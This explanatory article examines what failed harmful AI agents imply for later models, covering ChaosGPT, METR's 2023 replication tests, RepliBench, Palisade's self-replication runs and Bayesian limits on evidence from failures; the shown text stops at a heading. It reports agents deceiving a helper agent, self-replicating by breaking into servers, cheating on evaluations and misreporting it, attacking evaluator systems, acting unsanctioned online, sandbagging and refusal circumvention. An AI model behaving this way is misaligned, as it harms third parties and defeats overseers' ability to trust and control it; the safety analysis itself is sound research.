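# What failed harmful AI agents tell us about the risk from later models

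## What happened when AI agents were first told to do harm?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Hobbyists began building agents in large numbers in the spring of 2023, and almost immediately somebody gave one, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. Since then people have told agents to do harmful things in stunts, safety tests and real attacks, and many of the attempts have failed. People have argued since ChaosGPT about how reassuring these failures are. Answering that requires forecasting, because the agents that failed are always older than the ones people worry about.

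### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous programmer posted a YouTube video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity", which drew over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*. The video showed a modified copy of Auto-GPT to which the programmer had given a new goal. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards, who made Auto-GPT and released it for free, had intended it as a business tool. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* quotes his original demonstration, an AI that would develop and run companies "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth".

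*ChaosGPT* (2023), a post on the forum Scanalyst, lists all the human input: a name, the description "Destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and five goals, which were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Everything else in the session came from the program. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the program could access the web, open and store files, exchange messages with other GPT agents, and run code.

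Accounts differ on which model the project used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, the older of the two OpenAI models that Auto-GPT could use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the project as a conversion of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The discrepancy matters because a failure by GPT-3.5 would be weak evidence about GPT-4 and even weaker evidence about later models.

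Auto-GPT normally stopped after each action and waited for the user to approve the next one. The programmer turned this off by choosing "continuous mode", which the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Auto-GPT*, called "potentially dangerous" and did not recommend. The program showed a final warning and asked for a yes or no, and the programmer typed "y", according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

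Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) followed the run step by step. The agent first generated a line of text about the need to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, then searched Google for them. One news article it found named the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the agent's next output proposed tweeting about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. The agent posted two tweets that morning, fifteen minutes apart. Later it started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. The main agent then produced a plan to deceive the second agent and instructed it to ignore its programming. When that failed, the main agent went back to searching Google. According to Vice, the run's only effect on the world was two tweets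 from an account with 19 followers.

A second video followed within days. By then the agent had generated text stating that destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have, and it had put more achievable goals first, starting with manipulation through Twitter. Its plan included concealing its true intentions. Its Twitter account then posted that "the masses are easily swayed", with hashtags for domination and control, and told one user that humanity was doomed. ChaosGPT achieved nothing beyond attracting followers. The account had about 2,600 when Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* appeared, and 9,778 when the Scanalyst post went up in mid-April.

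### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot search the web or post a tweet by itself. Auto-GPT added a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and prompts. It did not change the model. As Latent Space pointed out, the project involved no training, only calls to existing models in a loop. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* explains the steps of this loop, which are described below with examples from ChaosGPT's first minutes.

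1. The scaffold writes a prompt. It contains the agent's name, character and goals, the commands it may use, the format its reply must have, and a summary of everything so far. On the first pass the summary reads only "I was created".
2. The model replies in fixed fields: thoughts, reasoning, a plan, criticism of the plan, and one command. For ChaosGPT the thought concerned destructive weapons and the command was a web search.
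3. The scaffold reads the command out of the reply and runs it. This is the tool call.
4. The result comes back, here a page about the Tsar Bomba, and the scaffold stores it in a database along with the model's reply.
5. The scaffold has the model summarise the stored record, puts the summary into a new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The model keeps only what the scaffold gives back to it on each pass, so the agent loses any fact the summary leaves out. The "thoughts" that made the videos so watchable were one of the fields the scaffold required the model to fill in.

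An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. Definitions vary slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses planning, adaptation and "little to no human oversight". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by the loop, which lets them try something, see the outcome and change their approach. ChaosGPT is an agent by either definition. Neither definition implies competence, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a competent agent needs all the parts, but that putting them together isn't enough to make it competent.

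News reports tend to blur the distinction between model and scaffold by naming only the model when the two failed together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with an interface, web access and other components.

Running the loop costs money, because the user pays for the text the model reads and writes on every pass. According to Auto-GPT's page, a day of development could cost $20. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and serves as a measure of computing effort. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved agents' performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

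Numbers like that come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ChaosGPT was never tested on one, but agents of its type were within two months. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Vicuna in Auto-GPT-style agents on two benchmarks: WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. It also tested giving the agent suggestions from a smaller model trained for such tasks, which raised scores significantly. The paper varied both the model and the setup around it, while a single public run can't show how much each contributed to the result.

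The helper's refusal to research weapons shows the difference between capability, which is what a system can do when it tries and is well set up, and propensity, which is how likely it is to attempt something given the chance. GPT-3.5 could answer questions about famous bombs, so the refusal was a matter of propensity. If The Decoder is right that the main agent also ran on GPT-3.5, the same model refused in one role and went along in the other, and only the text it was given can explain the difference. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a related reason not to judge an agent by its model's answers to questions. Inside a scaffold, the model receives longer and more complex inputs and acts on an environment as well as replying to a person, so its answers may not predict its behavior.

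Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability through better prompting, better tools, fine-tuning (further training) or more computing power. ChaosGPT got almost none of this. Its maker took a program that was days old, typed in a persona and five goals, and pressed "y".

### Two readings of the failure

Hardly anyone at the time thought ChaosGPT itself was dangerous. One user did, in the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's community forum, suspecting that the silliness about the Tsar Bomba was a ruse and calling for an immediate shutdown. Another user replied that OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 at hacking and found it less efficient than a human professional. The serious disagreement was about what ChaosGPT's failure implied for the future.

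Vice's second article comes close to concluding from the episode that the danger is fanciful, although its claim that "we do not currently have much to fear" is limited to the present. The article ends by calling ChaosGPT's output an echo of science fiction, social media and other human writing. This is a weak argument about danger, because an agent's search commands still run and its tweets still go out, wherever the words around them came from.

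Sarah Constantin made a better case, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023) summarises and disputes. She accepted that a powerful enough goal-driven AI would threaten human survival. But she argued that such a system would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when that model changes, and she thought nobody was close to building either. She considered agents like Auto-GPT a weak imitation of such a system at best. She did not expect the real thing in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s.

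This version explicitly assumes that agents would go on lacking the causal understanding and stable goals that ChaosGPT lacked for a long time, because the next model would bring a different kind of improvement. Mowshowitz doubted this. He expected models to gain causal understanding as their general picture of the world improved, and he thought years of tinkering with scaffolds could give agents stable enough goals. He was most confident that people would keep trying because of the money to be made from a working agent.

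Some people read ChaosGPT as a warning that others would try to use AI agents for harm, and that they failed only because the models were too weak. Hendrycks and colleagues called it "merely a warning" because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The Center for AI Safety, where they worked, invoked the "unilateralist's curse" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*: when many people can each take an action alone, the least cautious of them decides for everybody. If someone builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person has to tell it to cause that harm. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *auto gpt open sourced disaster* welcomed the attempt, arguing that the model was "still too dumb" to succeed and that the public would be alarmed early enough for it to be useful.

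Mowshowitz developed that last thought into a policy argument. He argued that people would turn models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better that they start with weak ones. Society would then meet gradually stronger agents, with warnings along the way, instead of very capable ones all at once. This works only if the danger grows slowly enough for the warnings to come in time.

The warning reading also rests on assumptions, some safer than others. Somebody will certainly give an agent a harmful instruction, since somebody already has. It is less certain that somebody would do so with an agent that worked, because the maker of ChaosGPT was putting on a show and may well have relied on its being harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues have better evidence that somebody would in Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and whose motive, they write,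 was to bring about the end of the world. The weakest assumption is that only the model's limited ability prevented harm. ChaosGPT also had no money and no access to weapons, and it ran on OpenAI's servers. Another commenter in the same LessWrong thread observed that OpenAI could stop such an agent by banning it, while nobody has that control over an agent built on a model that anyone can download. Better models do not remove all of these obstacles by themselves.

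A comment on LessWrong's *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* illustrates what divides the two camps. The commenter recalled the story of an audience in 1895 that fled from a film of an approaching train, and said viewers of ChaosGPT were making a similar mistake because the agent had effectively no chance of success. But a filmed train can never hit anyone, whereas the mechanism behind ChaosGPT was "only harmless for now".

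Auto-GPT was also failing at harmless work, which both readings leave out. Mowshowitz looked for things it had accomplished and found little beyond some reports of useful market research. Agents got distracted or stuck in loops, and left tasks unfinished. Auto-GPT's developers wrote on its page that it might do poorly in complex business settings, and asked users to send in their results if it did well. Since it could not be relied on to run a small business, its failure to do harm is almost no evidence of how hard it is to attack humanity, or how well humanity's defences would hold.

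### Three questions that a failure raises

Much of the disagreement over ChaosGPT came from treating three questions as one: what that agent could do, what the same model could have done in a better setup, and what later models would do. The probability that an agent completes a given harmful task depends on its model, scaffold and token budget. ChaosGPT's run is evidence about that probability for one model, one scaffold and one budget.

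The evidence about that combination is fairly good. The agent could search, tweet, ask another agent for help and execute code, though Vice's accounts don't mention it executing any. A few sessions on video are a small sample, but nobody has argued that a hundred more would have ended differently.

The same model's capability, by contrast, corresponds to the highest value of P that a determined user could reach by choosing s and b while m stays fixed. That maximum is at least as high as the value for any setup someone has tried, so a failed run doesn't put an upper limit on it. How much higher it might be depends on how much the setup contributed to the failure, which ChaosGPT's maker was in no position to find out. Mowshowitz thought looping was "easy enough to fix" and expected tinkering to show before long which problems came from the model and which needed only the right scaffold.

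For later models, m changes, and the ChaosGPT videos don't show how fast. A forecaster needs other evidence of how fast models improve, and in this case they improved a lot. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though with no defenders active.

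## Why do harmful agents fail?

The reason an agent failed affects what we can infer about later models. An agent that ran out of tokens may succeed with the same model and a larger token budget. An agent that lacked a skill needs a better model or further training, while one that refused may already have had the skill. We can't tell from ChaosGPT's videos which explanation is right, but researchers who tested agents more carefully that year recorded what went wrong in each run.

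### METR's 2023 replication study

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own scaffold and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and change its strategy when the current one fails. The study came from METR, formerly ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

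Three of its four agents ran on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The simplest agent could only run commands and write notes to itself. The other three could also hand subtasks to new copies of themselves or to a web-browsing agent. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a student into giving away a Harvard login with a phishing email. The student had consented, and human overseers were there to intercept the emails. The researchers made the tasks easier than replication, reasoning that a system able to replicate in the real world could do most or all of them.

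Each agent tried each task once, and 9 of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, setting up a language model on a rented server, and the phishing attack.

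In one phishing attempt, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent delegated the research to a copy of itself but didn't mention Harvard. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent then personalised its email for the wrong person. It imitated Harvard's login page from a written summary, and the result was completely unconvincing. It gave up on the first web host it tried because of a security check, then got stuck on the second host's site clicking the wrong element.

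The other cases involved similar errors. Agents invented results, including names and email addresses of a company's employees. They concluded that valid credentials were wrong when the error was in their own code. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Another agent was told to make sure that its scaffold always restarted after a crash, but it wrote a command that would have shut down the real scaffold if it had been on that machine.

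Refusals did not count as failures, because the overseers overrode them. When a model declined the task, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence about making a plan, and the model usually carried on. Overseers did this ten times in the phishing run.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with ability. To make the results reproducible, the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, and they noted that the loops might be sensitive to small changes in temperature, fine-tuning or the scaffold. They also found that the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, which they suggested might be an effect of fine-tuning for helpfulness. But the pre-release version also had a much shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which could also explain the difference.

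Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to replicate themselves, and that casual users of the same models were highly unlikely to come close without fine-tuning. But they wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because better scaffolds or fine-tuning could produce a stronger agent from the same model. They also didn't think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times the effective computing power, unless someone ran further tests during that training.

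Later models do much better. All four agents tested in 2023 failed to set up a language model on a server, although the researchers had given them an account. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, in which they had to break into a test server before installing a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of the 36 runs it did not refuse. METR's own conclusions have also changed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it concluded that these agents were plausibly able to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so.

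### Seven causes of failure

These tests suggest seven reasons why harmful agents fail. A forecaster needs to know what would remove each one and how quickly. The timings below are rough estimates.

| Cause | What would remove it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or skill | A better model, or fine-tuning | Months, often with the next model |
| Lost plans and repeated errors | A better model, sometimes a scaffold with better memory | Months, sometimes sooner |
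| Poor tools | Somebody building better ones | Days to months, with the same model |
| Too small a budget | More money | At once |
| Refusal | Different wording, fine-tuning or another model | At once for many models, slower for well-guarded ones |
| Outside defences | A stronger agent or a weaker target | No set pace, since defenders improve too |
| A faulty test | Repairing the test | At once |

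A failure caused by poor tools, a small budget or a faulty test is almost no reason to expect the next attempt to fail. During one run, METR's overseers had to fix a bug in their own browsing tool. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing effort even changes how fast the best models appear to improve. Outside defences, such as the web host's security check, don't depend on the agent, so a forecast about that check has to cover what web hosts will do as well as what models will do.

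The causes also overlap. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the later stages of their test to an overflowing context window or a file transfer that timed out "rather than capability limits". If so, a better setup should fix them. But on the same hardware and in the same scaffold, an older version of Alibaba's Qwen model produced no working copies in 25 runs, while a newer version with the same number of parameters produced 4 in 31. The sample is small, but it suggests that a better model can work within limits that defeat a worse one. A forecaster who blames the setup should therefore expect progress from either a better setup or a better model.

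### RepliBench and the replication tests of 2026

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, breaks replication into its parts more thoroughly than METR had. It covers four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines while evading human control. It has 65 tasks in 20 families. In one family the agent signs up for a cloud computing account, in another it copies weights past security measures, and in another it fakes a selfie and an identity card to pass a customer check. AISI ran everything in sealed environments with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

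None of the seven models tested could do every part. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. The measure, pass@10, is generous because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as ordering the right machine from a cloud provider or making a cryptocurrency payment. They still failed at the identity check, at setting up copies that would keep running, and at getting past more realistic defences around model weights.

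AISI had reason to expect later models to pass the identity check, because many of the fake identity cards were crude images drawn with simple graphics code, and image generators had improved since the tests. Models had more trouble with the later steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but still struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025.

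AISI built the benchmark only to identify models that probably can't replicate, because they can't do all the parts. A model that can do them all might still fail to put them together, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a perfect score would not show that a model would try. Failing the benchmark is also evidence only about the route to replication that the benchmark describes. An agent that takes over other people's servers doesn't need to buy any, so it never faces the identity check.

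Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, tested a route of that sort in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The commercial models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model, which anybody can download. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81% of runs. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, copying itself, succeeded in 33%. In one run it broke into three machines in a row and copied itself across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

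The researchers had made the servers easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness, had no defensive software, and exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. The agent also knew the address of its target, while an agent on the open internet would first have to find a vulnerable machine with suitable hardware. The researchers think finding one is probably the main remaining bottleneck.

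Agents that could run on cheaper hardware would have more targets to choose from. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models small enough to run on devices such as Android TV boxes. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests were simplified and left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

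Some agents fail because they make a mistake somewhere in a long sequence of steps. A modest gain in reliability can make such an agent usually succeed, without any new skill. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it finishes about 36% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%.

### Why refusal and inability look alike

A refused task and a failed attempt both score zero. If a model refuses a share r of its runs and succeeds in a share c of the rest, its score over all runs is S = (1 − r) × c. The same S can come from a model that rarely refuses but has little ability, or from a capable model that mostly refuses. Air and colleagues counted refusals separately, so readers can tell these cases apart.

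| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, all runs | Success, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

Over all runs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look equally capable, at 15% and 14%. They failed for different reasons. Opus 4.5 usually tried and did not finish, while GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in a third of the runs it attempted. Somebody who got around the refusals would gain very little with Opus 4.5 and might double the success rate with GPT-5.4. (This assumes that the refused runs would have gone like the others. They might not have, if refusals clustered around certain descriptions of the task.)

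Refusals also rose across three successive OpenAI models, from 6% of runs to 33% and then 56%, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would have underestimated how much the models' ability had grown.

If agents fail because they refuse, we can expect them to keep failing only while the refusals hold, and only for people who can't switch to a different model, whereas agents that lack the ability will fail until there is a better model or a better setup. The Qwen models in the replication study often refused, but inconsistently, and rewording the task could get around the refusal. Users of open-weight models can also remove refusals by fine-tuning. Companies that host their own models can guard them better. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but for two models released six months apart, the later one took its experts about 40 times as much effort. Refusals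 therefore protect against casual misuse of a hosted model, but they are very weak evidence about what the same model could do for somebody who had stolen its weights.

### Finding the cause in a transcript

Pass rates show how often agents fail "but not why", according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. To find the cause, evaluators read the transcript, a log of everything the model wrote, each tool call and each result. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how its researchers did this for 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles. Nine anonymised models tried each of 71 puzzles ten times. In each puzzle, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string of characters called a flag.

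The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts by hand and noted anything that suggested a bug or a poorly configured agent. They then measured the length of every transcript and recorded which tools each model had called. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and had another language model label individual messages.

The worst problem showed up in the transcript lengths. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of an apology for not complying. B4 had been submitting the apologies as answers to the puzzle. It called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had never tried. A pass rate alone would have made B4 look less capable than the evidence justified.

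Other models gave up without openly refusing. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. One of them, A1, ended an attempt with a long farewell to "My dearest friend", in which it said that the program files it needed were missing. It is hard to tell whether these models were unwilling or unable to do the task, since a model that has given up will describe the task as hopeless whether or not it is.

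The transcripts also showed faults in the setup. The scaffold required a tool call in every message, but three models complied less than 75% of the time. AISI thought that changing the prompts might raise this rate. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. In 31% of the transcripts from B5, the newest model from its developer, there was a warning that the developer's usage policy had been violated. B5 still solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, which may well understate its ability.

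A transcript can suggest why an agent failed, but confirming the cause takes an experiment. AISI acknowledged that its data did not show which of these problems would disappear with different prompts or a different scaffold. To find out, an evaluator has to change the suspected cause and rerun the test, as METR's overseers did with refusals. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is even harder to find this way because it can look like an honest mistake.

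### When the success is false

Evaluators also read transcripts to check successes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and AISI did something similar for its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software in case it leaked the answer.

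Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, which suggested to AISI that how developers train a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does. METR also wrote that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

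Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't rely on the models to report their own cheating. When asked afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

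Marking every cheated run as a failure doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. AISI misconfigured one test, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The run couldn't measure the skill under test, because no model could have passed, but it was good evidence of propensity, because the agent attempted an attack that nobody had asked for. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

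### Which obstacles did experts expect to last?

In 2025 AISI asked experts what still kept current AI systems from automating most cognitive work. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues) combined the interviews with a literature review and a workshop, and AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarised the results that October. The obstacles listed overlap heavily with the reasons agents fail. The list is of limited use as a forecast of harm, however, because AISI mostly interviewed people who thought that scaling up language models would be enough, and so heard less from those most likely to expect lasting obstacles. Automating most cognitive work is also much harder than carrying out one harmful task.

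Difficulty with long tasks was the first cause of failure to weaken. In October 2025, AISI wrote that people still had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but that this could soon change. METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, models would complete month-long tasks by 2030, with a 50% success rate. Within a few months, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. In hacking tests, AISI found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling faster over time.

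Most of the experts considered AI systems' lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. A year later, AI systems no longer lack such insight in mathematics, where they have solved famous open problems. Harmful agents were never likely to need much original insight, since the break-ins in the replication tests used well-known types of weakness.

Errors that build up over a long task are still an obstacle for small models, as Zhou and Freeman's results show, but much less of one for large models. The experts also pointed to tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers can't easily reward a model for doing them well. This gives little reason to expect models to keep failing at hacking or replication, because developers can easily tell whether a login works or a copied model answers, and so can train for these skills as readily as for ordinary programming.

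Adaptability is harder to judge. Some of the experts thought fully general AI would need continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. The small model that worked out eight unfamiliar types of hardware adapted within a single task. This is a more modest ability, but it may be enough for an agent that only has to spread.

The least settled obstacle is the messiness of real environments. AISI's example in 2025 was a vending machine business that failed to make a profit after Anthropic put a Claude model in charge. The replication results since then come from servers that researchers had prepared. In July 2026, AISI accidentally exposed real targets to agents when it gave the agents internet access for 122 runs of a hacking test with the developers' safety filters off. In 19 instances, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, sometimes against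 real people and organisations. The attempts were unsuccessful, according to the AISI paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

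## How strong is the evidence from a failure?

Suppose evaluators have read the transcripts, fixed the faults they found and rerun the test, and the agent still fails. The more likely a capable model would have been to pass the same test, the more this failure should lower our estimate of the model's ability. We can calculate how much using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

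### Bayes' rule and a failed test

Write C for "the model is capable of the task" and F for "the model failed the test". The rule is:

P(C | F) = P(C) × P(F | C) / [P(C) × P(F | C) + P(not C) × P(F | not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability we gave before the test that the model has the capability. P(F | C) is the probability that a model with the capability fails the test.

Suppose the prior probability that a model is capable is 30%, and that an incapable model always fails. In a weak test, with poor tools or a small token budget, a capable model might fail half the time. The probability that the model is capable and fails is then 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability that it is incapable is 0.70. After a failure, the probability that it is capable is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. In a strong test, which a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same calculation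 gives 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.70), or about 2%.

ChaosGPT's run was a weaker test than either. If a model capable of catastrophic harm would have failed 95% of the time with ChaosGPT's tools and instructions, the failure lowers the probability that ChaosGPT's model had that capability from 30% to 29%.

The conclusion also depends on the forecaster's prior. If the developer's previous model could already do the task, a forecaster might start out 90% confident that the new model can too, and a failure in the weak test would lower that only to 82%. The model probably failed because of a problem with the test, not because it lacks the ability.

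A test result doesn't include a value for P(F | C), so evaluators mostly guess it from how much care they took. They can also measure it by training a model to hide an ability it has and then checking whether the test finds it.

### What zero successes rule out

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they try a treatment on a few patients and see no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact formula for this situation and warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

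If an agent's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails all n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. When all n runs fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When an agent fails all n of its runs at a task, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. This is a good approximation for more than about 30 runs. In METR's 2023 study, each agent tried each task only once, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

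How low the bound on a model's success rate needs to be depends on how many times someone will try. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, treats a problem as practically out of reach if a model gets it wrong 128 times out of 128, which puts the bound at about 2.3%. That threshold is reasonable for studying training, but an attacker with a 2.3% chance per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Testers who want to rule out a rare success therefore need many more runs than the attacker is likely to make.

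AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, use far fewer attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so. If the earlier version had failed ten times, its true success rate could still have been 26%. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get all three successes about 11% of the time.

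### Runs that share a bad setup

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but an agent's runs often aren't. If the scaffold cuts off every command after 30 seconds and the attack needs a minute, every run will fail for the same reason.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes for groups of related test questions. If results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. If they are uncorrelated, each result counts separately. For cases in between, survey statisticians use Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation between results. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the number of independent runs they are worth. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 runs are worth about nine, and the upper bound after 100 failures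 rises from 3% to about 28%. (Kish's formula concerns averages, so this is a rough guide.)

The textbook margin of error doesn't help here, because it is zero when every run fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The same thing happens in the Bayesian calculation. Five independent failures in the weak test would lower the 30% prior to 1.3%. But suppose a capable model's 50% failure rate comes entirely from a 50% chance that the tester's scaffold is broken. A capable model would then fail all five runs or none, and the estimate after the fifth failure would still be 18%, the same as after the first. Further failures would lower the estimate only if the tester changed the setup.

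### Why a success proves more

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task in at least one setup, but a failure doesn't rule out success in setups nobody has tried. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, says a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. Under this definition, disproving a capability means ruling out even the reasonable prompts that nobody has thought of.

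A success changes the estimate more than a failure does, even though successes can be false, as AISI's work on cheating showed. If an incapable model would pass the weak test 5% of the time by finding a leaked answer, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 30% to 81%, whereas a failure lowers it only to 18%. If evaluators check the transcript and find no shortcut, the pass is close to proof that the model can do that task.

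### The inability argument

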